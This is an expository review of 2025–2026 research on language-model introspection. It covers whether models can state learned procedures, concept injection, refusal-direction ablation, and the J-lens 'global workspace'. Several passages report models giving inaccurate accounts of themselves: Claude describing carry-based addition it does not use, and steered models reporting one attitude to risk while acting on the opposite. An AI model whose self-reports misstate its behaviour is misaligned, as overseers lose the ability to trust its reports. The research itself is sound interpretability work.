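So far the models have had to name a habit, a number or an answer. For *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), researchers asked for a procedure. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks in a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers with no written working:

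- sort a short list of numbers in increasing order
- look up two symbols in a table of numbers, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and find the colour for the result in a second table
- play a small invented board game on a four-by-four grid, in which a piece can capture only when it moves off certain squares
- give the first move of a chess puzzle

The lookup task is the clearest example, because a correct explanation would have to mention subtraction. Suppose the tables match alpha to 41, delta to 29, and 12 to green. The answer to "alpha, delta" is then green, because 41 − 29 = 12. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with every example, so the model had to learn to subtract and couldn't memorise the colours.

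After training, the researchers asked each model to justify its answers. For every task except chess, they also asked it to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Another language model, which had the real rules, graded the replies. The models got better at the tasks, but their explanations mostly did not improve. They invented rules for the board game and misdescribed the reasons for their moves. Sorting was the only task for which they often gave the right rule, though they sometimes claimed to be sorting alphabetically.

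The success on sorting may not mean much, because increasing order is the obvious guess. The same problem arose when the researchers replaced subtraction with addition in the lookup task. The trained model often stated the correct rule, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

Letting the models reason in writing didn't enable them to state what they had learned. In one experiment, both models wrote out their reasoning and were rewarded for good moves in the board game. They learned to play well, but neither learned to state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b still denied knowing them.

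Some of these failures may have occurred because the models learned narrow tricks and so had no general rule to report. They often did notably worse when a task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a number into a sorted list. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about the game, so their poor explanations of it are weak evidence that they couldn't state what they had learned.

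### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In the sorting and lookup tasks, the researchers had to infer the model's computation from what the task required. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares an explanation with the computation itself. The researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered simple prompts, including 36 + 59, without written working.

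Children learn at school to add from the right, so they need the carry before they can work out the tens digit. First, 6 + 9 = 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95.

Claude instead runs two computations in parallel, neither of which involves carrying. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its exact last digit. Suppose the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, and the other computation adds the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final 5. The range contains ten consecutive whole numbers, so only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

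When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that this is because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic by having to predict the right digits. Nothing in training required its explanations to match how it did the calculation.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so the researchers could have missed a path that carries the 1. Even so, Claude's description would still leave out the two paths they found. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this omission, because the description is a correct account of how to add 36 and 59.

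### Why a trait is easier to report than an algorithm

Most of the successful reports describe a regularity in the model's behavior, not how the network produces it. A model that writes "x + 14" has given the relation between input and output, but not how its layers add 14. The same is true of the weights in the Macbeth condo example. Plunkett and colleagues call these weights part of an internal process, but estimated them from the model's choices. It is unknown whether the network multiplies five scores by five stored numbers or does something as odd as Claude's addition.

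This can't be the whole explanation, because "subtract the smaller number from the larger" is also a relation between input and output, and it takes only a few words to say. A reader's comment on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* offers a further reason. The training data contain plenty of text by and about the type of person who picks the risky lottery. A model can learn to make risky choices by becoming more like that type of person, who would also call themselves a risk-taker. But no familiar type of person looks at two Greek letters and subtracts their values to get a colour, so the model learns this as a reflex, without taking on a character who could explain it.

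The single-direction result fits this account well. If the model already has a representation of risk-taking that affects both its choices and its self-descriptions, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation, and one added vector is enough. But a new procedure has to be built from many parts, and the model would need an additional mechanism to read those parts before it could describe the procedure. Training on correct answers never rewards developing that mechanism.

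Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between the positive results and the lookup failures, although much of the positive evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the failures come from much smaller models. The model that described its preference for risk in every answer had only 9 billion weights, about as many as the smaller of the two models that failed at lookup. Stronger models might well do better at describing procedures, however.

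### Access or association

A model that calls itself risk-seeking after fine-tuning may do so because the training made it more like a risk-taker, without examining its own internals. Lindsey holds that the result requires models to use privileged access to their internals. Song and colleagues, in their study of grammar, suggest instead that the original training data already linked the behaviour with its description, for example unsafe code with talk of dangerous code, so fine-tuning on one would strengthen the other. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open for their own experiment and say they did not test whether the models introspect.

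The random weights make a simple version of this explanation less likely, because no text links Macbeth with a particular dislike of high ceilings. A more general association could still explain the result. People who keep choosing low ceilings tend to say they like them, and a model could have learned that connection for almost any attribute.

An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* suggests that training a model on a behaviour can easily lead it to report that behaviour too. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with arbitrary labels, then asked what its first word would be. The model tended to name the right label, though the fine-tuning had included no such questions. The paper presents this as an explanation of how introspective abilities arise. But the model could answer only with one of the 50 labels, so it could have ignored the question and responded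 to the prompt as it had learned to.

One can separate access from association by changing the state behind the behaviour and seeing whether the report changes too. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this by steering four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for more reward at a growing risk of loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires designed for people, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks. They counted an effect only if it was far outside the range that steering in random directions produced.

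Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour substantially in all 16 tests, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Directions built from explicit instructions to take risks affected both, but most of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. When those cues were removed, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

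These results seem to conflict with the fixed vector that made a model both take risks and admit to them, but the vectors may represent different things. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it probably represents something like "turn over more cards" rather than risk in general. Fine-tuning on many different lotteries would favour a direction that covers them all, and the model may use this direction when it describes itself. If so, a model can report a learned disposition only when training has stored it as a general trait rather than as a set of habits specific to particular tasks.

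No one could tell from the answer alone which of these had happened. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model to take risks, confirm that it describes itself correctly, and then remove the direction that produces its risky choices, without further training. If the model still called itself risk-seeking, the description would be only a label attached by training. Atkinson and colleagues' finding of shared parameters suggests that reports of decision weights, at least, are more than labels of this kind.

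Even a report that passes such a test may rely on one easily read signal. In some experiments, researchers disturb a model's activations and ask it where the disturbance is. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) that a simple probe could often recover the location even in untrained networks. A correct answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has wider access to its computation.

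The mechanism may not matter for some purposes. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats accurate self-description as a form of consistency between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour over a set of cases. Developers can measure this consistency and train for it, as the gain in Plunkett's experiment shows. They can also train the behaviour to match the description.

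But a model's self-reports can stop matching its behaviour again. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that moved behaviour with one that moved self-report, and could push both the same way. When they reversed one of the directions, the models reported one attitude to risk and acted on the opposite one in 69–89% of the combinations tried. A developer who has trained a model to describe itself correctly would therefore have to recheck its self-descriptions after any later change to its behaviour.

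## Whether models can report a concept placed in their activations

When a model has been trained to prefer risk, researchers can check its description of that preference against its choices. They can't check a report about an activation in the same way, because they usually don't know exactly what the activation represents. Lindsey avoided this problem by using steering to add a known concept to the model's activations and then asking the model whether it noticed anything. This method is called concept injection.

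### How the method works

To inject "bread", researchers build a direction for it from the prompt "Tell me about bread", pick a layer, and add the direction to the residual stream there:

new activation = old activation + α · v

Here v is the direction for bread and α is the strength of the injection. Nobody knows in advance which layer and strength will work, so Lindsey tried several strengths at evenly spaced layers in each of nine Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths of 2 and 4.

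In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before the question and continues while the model writes its reply. On control trials, the researchers inject nothing.

Another language model grades the replies. A reply succeeds only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and says yes before mentioning that concept. The last condition enforces Lindsey's rule that a report must not depend on text the model has already written. In one failed trial, Claude denied having an injected thought, called its mental state its "typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

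Naming the concept is the easier part of the task, because once the model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", the steering can make it produce the concept's name next. The "yes" is harder to explain. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore score detection and naming separately. To test naming alone, they also write the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model and check whether it can name the concept.

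### What Claude could report

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Most trials failed, and how they failed depended on the injection strength. When the injection was weak, the model usually just denied noticing an injected thought. Sometimes the denial showed the concept's influence, as when Opus 4.1 reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question. Random directions worked much less well. They had to be about as large as a concept direction at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 said yes in only 9 of 100 trials.

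The successful replies contain many details that nobody has checked. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 named Orion and the Big Dipper and wrote that the thought felt artificially placed. The experiment confirms that a concept related to constellations was injected. The remark about how the thought felt may be an embellishment, and Lindsey thinks the prompt's wording probably encouraged such remarks.

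The prompt also affects detection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### Telling thoughts from text, and recalling intentions

Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept makes a model misread its input, as if a word like "bread" had been in the prompt. He gave models an unrelated sentence and injected a concept on that sentence's tokens only. The models had to copy out the sentence in some trials and say what word they were thinking about in others. Every Claude model did both far more often than chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injected concept had not replaced the text. As Lindsey says, this is not very surprising, because the middle layers of a transformer hold much besides the input tokens.

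In a further experiment, Lindsey asked a model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, and wrote an unrelated answer such as "bread" into the model's reply, a practice called prefilling. When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, models usually replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the trial with a bread direction added to the activations for the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding a direction for another word, or adding the bread direction after the prefilled answer, did not have the same effect. The text was the same in every version, so the stored activations must have changed the answer. The model apparently decides whether it meant to say a word partly by comparing the word with what it was representing beforehand.

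This is a more natural use of introspection than detecting an injection, because recognising text that someone else inserted into its response is practically useful to a model. But the injection might also have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which rules out a change in the wording it perceived but not in the meaning. The best layer for this effect was slightly past the middle of the model, well before the best layer for detecting injections, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

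### Whether injection only pushes the model towards "yes"

An injected direction might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Opus 4.1 did not say yes any more often.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* points out a weakness in counting answers. Let d be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If those are the only possible answers, then

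probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose that injection adds 2 to d, the log-odds of a yes answer, whatever the question. If a question starts at d = −1, the probability of yes rises from 27% to 73%. If it starts at d = −10, as a question about whether the Earth is flat might, the probability rises from about 0.005% to 0.03%. Injection changes d by the same amount in both cases, but counting yes answers would reveal the change only in the first.

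*Introspection or entropy?* therefore measured d directly in 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question towards yes by almost exactly as much as it moved answers to plain factual questions, with a difference of 0.013. In several models, it also moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards no. Regardless of the question, the size of the shift depended mostly on how confident the model was before injection. This suggests that injection makes models less sure of any answer, including their normally confident denial of an injection.

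Results varied widely between models, though. Answers to the detection question shifted 4.14 more than answers to the factual ones in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and 2.83 less in one with 32 billion. It would be surprising if the smaller model were better at introspection, so much of this variation may come from how each model interprets the questions. But with such different models, an average near zero doesn't show that none of them detects anything.

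*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald) presents evidence against the idea that injection makes models more likely to answer yes to any question. It tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an activation from a middle layer to see which words it already favours. Even when the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on control trials. For unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered this ratio.

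Lederman and Mahowald also used nearly the same prompt to ask Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen said yes to this as often as it did about itself, so its yes answers there aren't evidence of introspection. At better layers, it said yes more often about itself, but even at one of these, a strong injection led it to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. The raw detection rate seems to overstate it.

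A model might also say yes because the injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept, and saying yes gives it an opening to do so. This explanation is easier to rule out. In one version of the prompt, Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that they would lose their reward if they mentioned any concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms.

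### How an injection turns a "no" into a "yes"

Macar and colleagues examined how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. They first tested whether some concept directions simply contain more of a single "yes" direction than others. If so, the difference between two concept directions, A − B, and its opposite, B − A, could not both make the model report an injection, because one would push it towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both differences made it report an injection 23.3% of the time.

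That result is evidence against a single direction for "yes", but it is consistent with the idea that any large disturbance lowers the model's confidence in "no". The circuit the researchers then described works in a similar way. They broke the outputs of the MLPs into simpler components, called features, and found a group that promote the answer "No". These "gate" features are most active without an injection, and weaken as an injection gets stronger in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

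Both accounts say that the model denies an injection by default and that injection weakens the denial. They disagree about whether some part of the model specifically detects the disturbance or injection just makes its answers less reliable. Many of the gates respond to negative answers in ordinary text, which suggests that they aren't specific to questions about the model's own state. But the earlier features respond to many different directions and feed into the same gates, as expected of an anomaly detector.

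Questions that don't ask for a yes or no answer avoid this problem. In experiments summarised by Macar and colleagues, Godet first found that injection pushed a Mistral model towards yes about equally for the detection question and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" However, the model also detected injections better than chance on a task that didn't require a yes or no answer. Zou and colleagues' test, which asked where an injection occurred, has the same advantage, since a push towards yes doesn't favour any position. But Rubin and colleagues' probes of untrained networks suggest that a model could identify the position without much introspection.

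### Whether the model knows what the concept is

Qwen and Llama seem to fall back on a typical noun when they can't identify a concept injected into their activations. If they could read the concept's content, one would expect even their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and examined the wrong guesses. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

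They then tried to change naming without changing detection. In the usual prompt, the model acknowledges the set-up with "Ok." They replaced this with the concept itself, for example "Bread." This hint helped naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at the layer where it improved most, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

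In another experiment with Qwen, the injection stopped just before the reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. When the injection continued during the reply, wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The most natural explanation is that the model first reports an injection, and the continuing injection then gradually pushes it towards the right word.

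*Introspection or entropy?* describes a more direct test, in which the prompt asked about a particular concept, such as oceans, after an injection of either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer yes when the concept matched. These results fit Macar and colleagues' finding that detection and naming depend mostly on different layers of Gemma.

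*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami et al., 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B could classify how strongly a concept had been injected well above chance, but failed to pick the concept from a list. A model could judge strength by detecting a general disturbance, without identifying the concept.

The best evidence that some information about an injected concept reaches a model's report comes from Qwen 32B. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier turn of the conversation and removed it before asking the question, so continued steering couldn't supply the answer. With a helpful prompt, the model's choice among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about which one they had injected, out of a maximum of about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9).

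Information about the concept remains in the stored activations and can affect the model's answer. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this could happen without the model recognising anything about its own state, since earlier steering may only make the concept slightly more likely as an output. Neither side has a test that clearly distinguishes a model that recognises "a thought about bread" from one that has only become more likely to say "bread".

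A success counted in Lindsey's 20% figure may therefore combine a real detection with a name that came from the steering. Lindsey more or less accepts this and thinks the detection is the part that needs explaining.

### Whether the model can tell an injection from any other oddity

Singh and colleagues asked whether a model that reports an injected concept has detected a change to its activations or has only noticed something odd. Lindsey's design can't distinguish these because every trial is either normal or injected, so the activations are changed on exactly the trials where something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the researchers inject nothing into its activations.

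They first gave models only the two original choices, an injected thought or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on normal trials, and Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. But both models frequently reported an injected thought on gaslit trials.

This part of the result is open to some doubt. A prompt that tells a model it is obsessed with bread does, loosely speaking, put a thought about bread into it, and the model had no better option. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, which attributed the oddity to the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-way test and failed the three-way one.

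These failures are striking because the models could have recognised a gaslit trial without introspection, by reading the sentence about the obsession in the prompt. The models may have struggled with the three-way question itself, in which case a more capable model could do better. But until one does, there is little reason to think that a report of an injected thought refers to the activations in particular.

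However, strange text does not always lead a model to report an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with "Bread.", the out-of-place word never caused either model to report an injection on control trials. The gaslighting prompt is also strange, but it asks the model to keep a concept in mind, which may produce activations quite like those from injection.

Singh and colleagues' experiment undermines the description of recognising injections as awareness of steering, but they don't claim that a real introspector would have to pass their test. A model might represent its own states correctly but not their causes, just as a person can notice a craving without knowing whether an advertisement prompted it. A model could also recognise injections without second-order representation, as their rule that only checks an activation's length does.

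### Signs of a hidden ability

Some models may detect injections more often than they report. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests and often to deny having thoughts, and earlier research found that refusals depend largely on a particular direction in the activations. Macar and colleagues removed refusal directions from Gemma 3 27B. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

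The false alarms are too few to account for the extra detections, so the change did more than make the model likelier to say yes regardless of injection. But in most of its detections, the model still got the concept wrong or didn't name it. The test also used the standard yes-or-no question, so a weaker tendency to say no could make any effect of injection on that answer easier to see, whether or not that effect reflects introspection.

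Part of the ability to detect an injected thought also seems to come from chatbot training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect. Preference training teaches the model, among other things, to reliably answer "no" when nothing has been injected, without which a "yes" would not show that it had detected anything.

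Macar and colleagues also improved detection by training a single vector and adding it to the model on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 75 percentage points and successful naming after detection rose by 55 points, with no false alarms. They think the vector brings out an existing ability, because the layers that matter stay much the same. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their study because training for the task may teach a model a trick specific to it.

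Changing the prompt can have almost as large an effect. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), Theia Vogel injected the concept "cat" into a Qwen model's activations, and the model denied that anything had happened. In later experiments by Kulveit and colleagues, Qwen 32B detected 0.3% of injections with the default prompt. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. The logit lens showed a clear signal in the middle layers that the final layers weakened.

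*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post by the researchers about their own work, reports that incorrect explanations, vague ones and poetic talk of resonance and echoes all produced similar shifts. The prompt therefore probably works by making "yes" an acceptable answer rather than by teaching the model where to look. This fits the idea that chatbot training suppresses a signal the model already has, but it gives little evidence of where the signal comes from.

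### What outsiders can and cannot settle

Different groups have reached opposite results on the same model. Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 31.7% in Llama 3.1 405B, whereas *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reported a failed replication. Results vary with the layer and strength of the injection and with the wording of the prompt. They also depend on how researchers count garbled replies, which Lederman and Mahowald left out of their percentages.

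Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also examined how accurate answers relate to the models' trained habit of denying mental states, and tested how much of the evidence can be explained without introspection. The results were "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of what had looked like introspection, and Shiller concludes that this generally weakens the case for introspection without ruling it out.

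How convincing this is depends partly on whether one expects training to produce introspection. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect this of current training methods, and so by default prefers a simpler explanation that covers most of the evidence. Someone who thought introspection a likely by-product of training could point to results that the simpler explanations don't account for, such as Qwen answering yes more often about itself than about other models at some layers.

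Outsiders can't run this test on the strongest candidates, Anthropic's Claude models, because injecting a concept requires access to the activations and Anthropic does not release the models' weights. Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. They could start with the controls that caused problems for Llama and Qwen: asking Claude whether a researcher has injected a thought into some other model, telling it in the prompt that it is obsessed with bread, and asking it about oceans after injecting the concept of masquerades.

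## Which internal representations can reach words

When Qwen reported an injected thought and then guessed "apple", the injection had affected its answer without supplying the concept's name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied which representations can supply a name. They looked for directions in Claude's activations that make particular words more likely, then tested whether the rest of the activation could also produce a report. Most of the work concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5.

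### Reading words from a middle layer

The logit lens applies a model's last step early. If W is the table that normally turns the final vector into token scores, then for an activation h from a middle layer the lens computes

scores = W · norm(h)

where norm is the rescaling that the model always does before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the activation.

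The logit lens assumes that the model represents "spider" with the same direction in its middle layers as in its final layer. This assumption is reasonable in late layers, but in earlier ones the lens often returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference between layers. Suppose a researcher makes a small change to h. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vector at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. For small changes the effect is close to proportional, so a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. They averaged them over the passages, over the positions where the change starts, and over the positions where it has its effect. The result is one table J for each layer, and the reading becomes

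scores = W · norm(J · h)

If J left every vector as it was, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single passage also reflects what the model is doing in that passage. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the pattern for spiders should make the model more likely to output "8". But few passages that involve spiders call for a leg count, so the effect on "8" mostly disappears from the average, while a tendency to mention spiders sooner or later remains.

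An older method, the tuned lens, also uses a table for each layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. It tends to give the answer too soon. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the model. *MicroLens* (2026), an independent comparison, found that the J-lens shows answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens.

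### Separating out the J-space

Each token has a lens vector, the direction that raises that token's score. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a weighted sum of enough lens vectors can equal practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors. They define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of k lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

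If a hundred arrows point outward in all directions from the centre of a sheet of paper, any point on the sheet can be reached using two neighbouring arrows, but a single arrow reaches only the points along it. Similarly, most activations lie some distance from the J-space. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and that point.

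In Claude's middle layers, the J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. In the first third of the model the lens shows little that makes sense, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token.

### Swapping one word for another

The words in the J-space might only mirror a decision made elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares words of this kind to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's pattern for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

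Suppose the model has silently picked soccer when asked to think of a sport, and the researchers want to change this to rugby. In a toy activation with three entries, let the lens vector for soccer be (1, 0, 0) and the one for rugby (0, 1, 0). The activation (3, 1, 5) then contains 3 units of soccer and 1 of rugby. Exchanging the amounts gives

(3, 1, 5) − 2 · (1, 0, 0) + 2 · (0, 1, 0) = (1, 3, 5)

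and the 5, which belongs to neither word, stays the same. Real lens vectors are not at right angles, so the researchers first solve for the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation.

After the real swap, Claude said it had thought of rugby. Swaps also changed its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" during the prompt about webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the text. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed to match the new concept 70% of the time.

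Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

### The part of a concept that reaches a report

A pattern for rugby outside the J-space might change Claude's answer just as well as one inside it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used Lindsey's subtraction method to make concept directions, then split each into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder.

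The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the direction's variance (here, its squared length). If the direction has length 10, the J-space part is about 2.5 long and the remainder about 9.7.

The researchers then repeated the swap for 14 categories, including sports, countries and animals. They counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
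|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept direction | 5% |

Every change was scaled to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The percentages therefore measure how well each direction can change a report, not how much it contributes at its natural size.

A version of concept injection gave a similar result. The researchers added each part to the activations only while Claude read the question about injected thoughts. They wrote the opening of its reply themselves, to test only whether it could name the concept. The injection stopped before Claude began writing, so it could not directly make Claude produce the word. Claude named the concept nearly as often with the J-space part as with a pure lens vector, but rarely with the remainder, even at several times the strength.

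The remainder's small effect could still have passed through the J-space if later layers computed the concept from the remainder and wrote the result there. To test this, the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, at every layer and position, to their values from an undisturbed run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection experiment.

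The remainder mattered more when the concept was a hidden step in reasoning. Swapping the remainder redirected 28% of answers, compared with 61% for the J-space part. Clamping reduced the 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also went through the J-space.

*Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes repeating the injection experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The model reported the J-space part and denied the remainder, but a natural language autoencoder could still identify the concept from the remainder. If that holds up, the remainder contains the concept, rather than just unrelated material that the subtraction failed to remove, and another model can translate it even though the Llama model does not report it.

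### Using information without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model can use a property of a text while the property's name is absent from the J-space. They showed Claude the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to say what part of speech that word would be.

When Claude continued the passage, it chose an adjective, "unacceptable", as the grammar required, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the top lens words. It did appear there, at three positions, when Claude had to name the part of speech. The researchers saw the same pattern for verb tense and for British spelling, where Claude continued with "colour" whether or not the lens showed anything about dialect.

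In a related test, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the character count. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping any number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared there, Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, so that Claude never wrote the number itself, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

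So a model may use a great deal of information that it cannot readily report, and even an accurate report of what is in the J-space can leave out most of what determines its behaviour. The model can report some of the missing information when a question requires it, but asking the question changes the state being asked about. In the grammar test, the question also came before the passage, whereas an auditor usually asks about something the model has already processed. A property that the model never put into words at the time may be harder to recover.

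Even when a word appears in the J-space, the model may not be using it. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during every task. Swapping it for "French" made Claude name the language as French and offer Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *MicroLens* also warns against treating decoded words as evidence of what a model uses.

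### A comparison with people

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes work mostly separately, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them, including those that produce speech. The theory is also an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the findings about reports don't depend on the answer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

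Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the human workspace. People can introspect on slow, step-by-step thinking, but they often invent explanations for other things they do. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a similar gap in Claude, whose account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the method it used. They say the evidence is still thin.

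The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, though these probably include many near-synonyms. Estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence that information enters the workspace all at once, as they believe it does in people. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as the researchers changed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other. If Claude used these later layers to report its input, it would probably name one country without indicating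 that the input was a blend.

### What the definition builds in

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on a model's words, so those directions should affect what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues note. If one removes the part of a concept that most promotes words, the rest should promote fewer words.

The better evidence comes from results that the definition does not guarantee. The lens came from ordinary text, yet its vectors can determine the answer to a question about injected thoughts. Swapping one animal for another also changed the leg count, and a single swap of France for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

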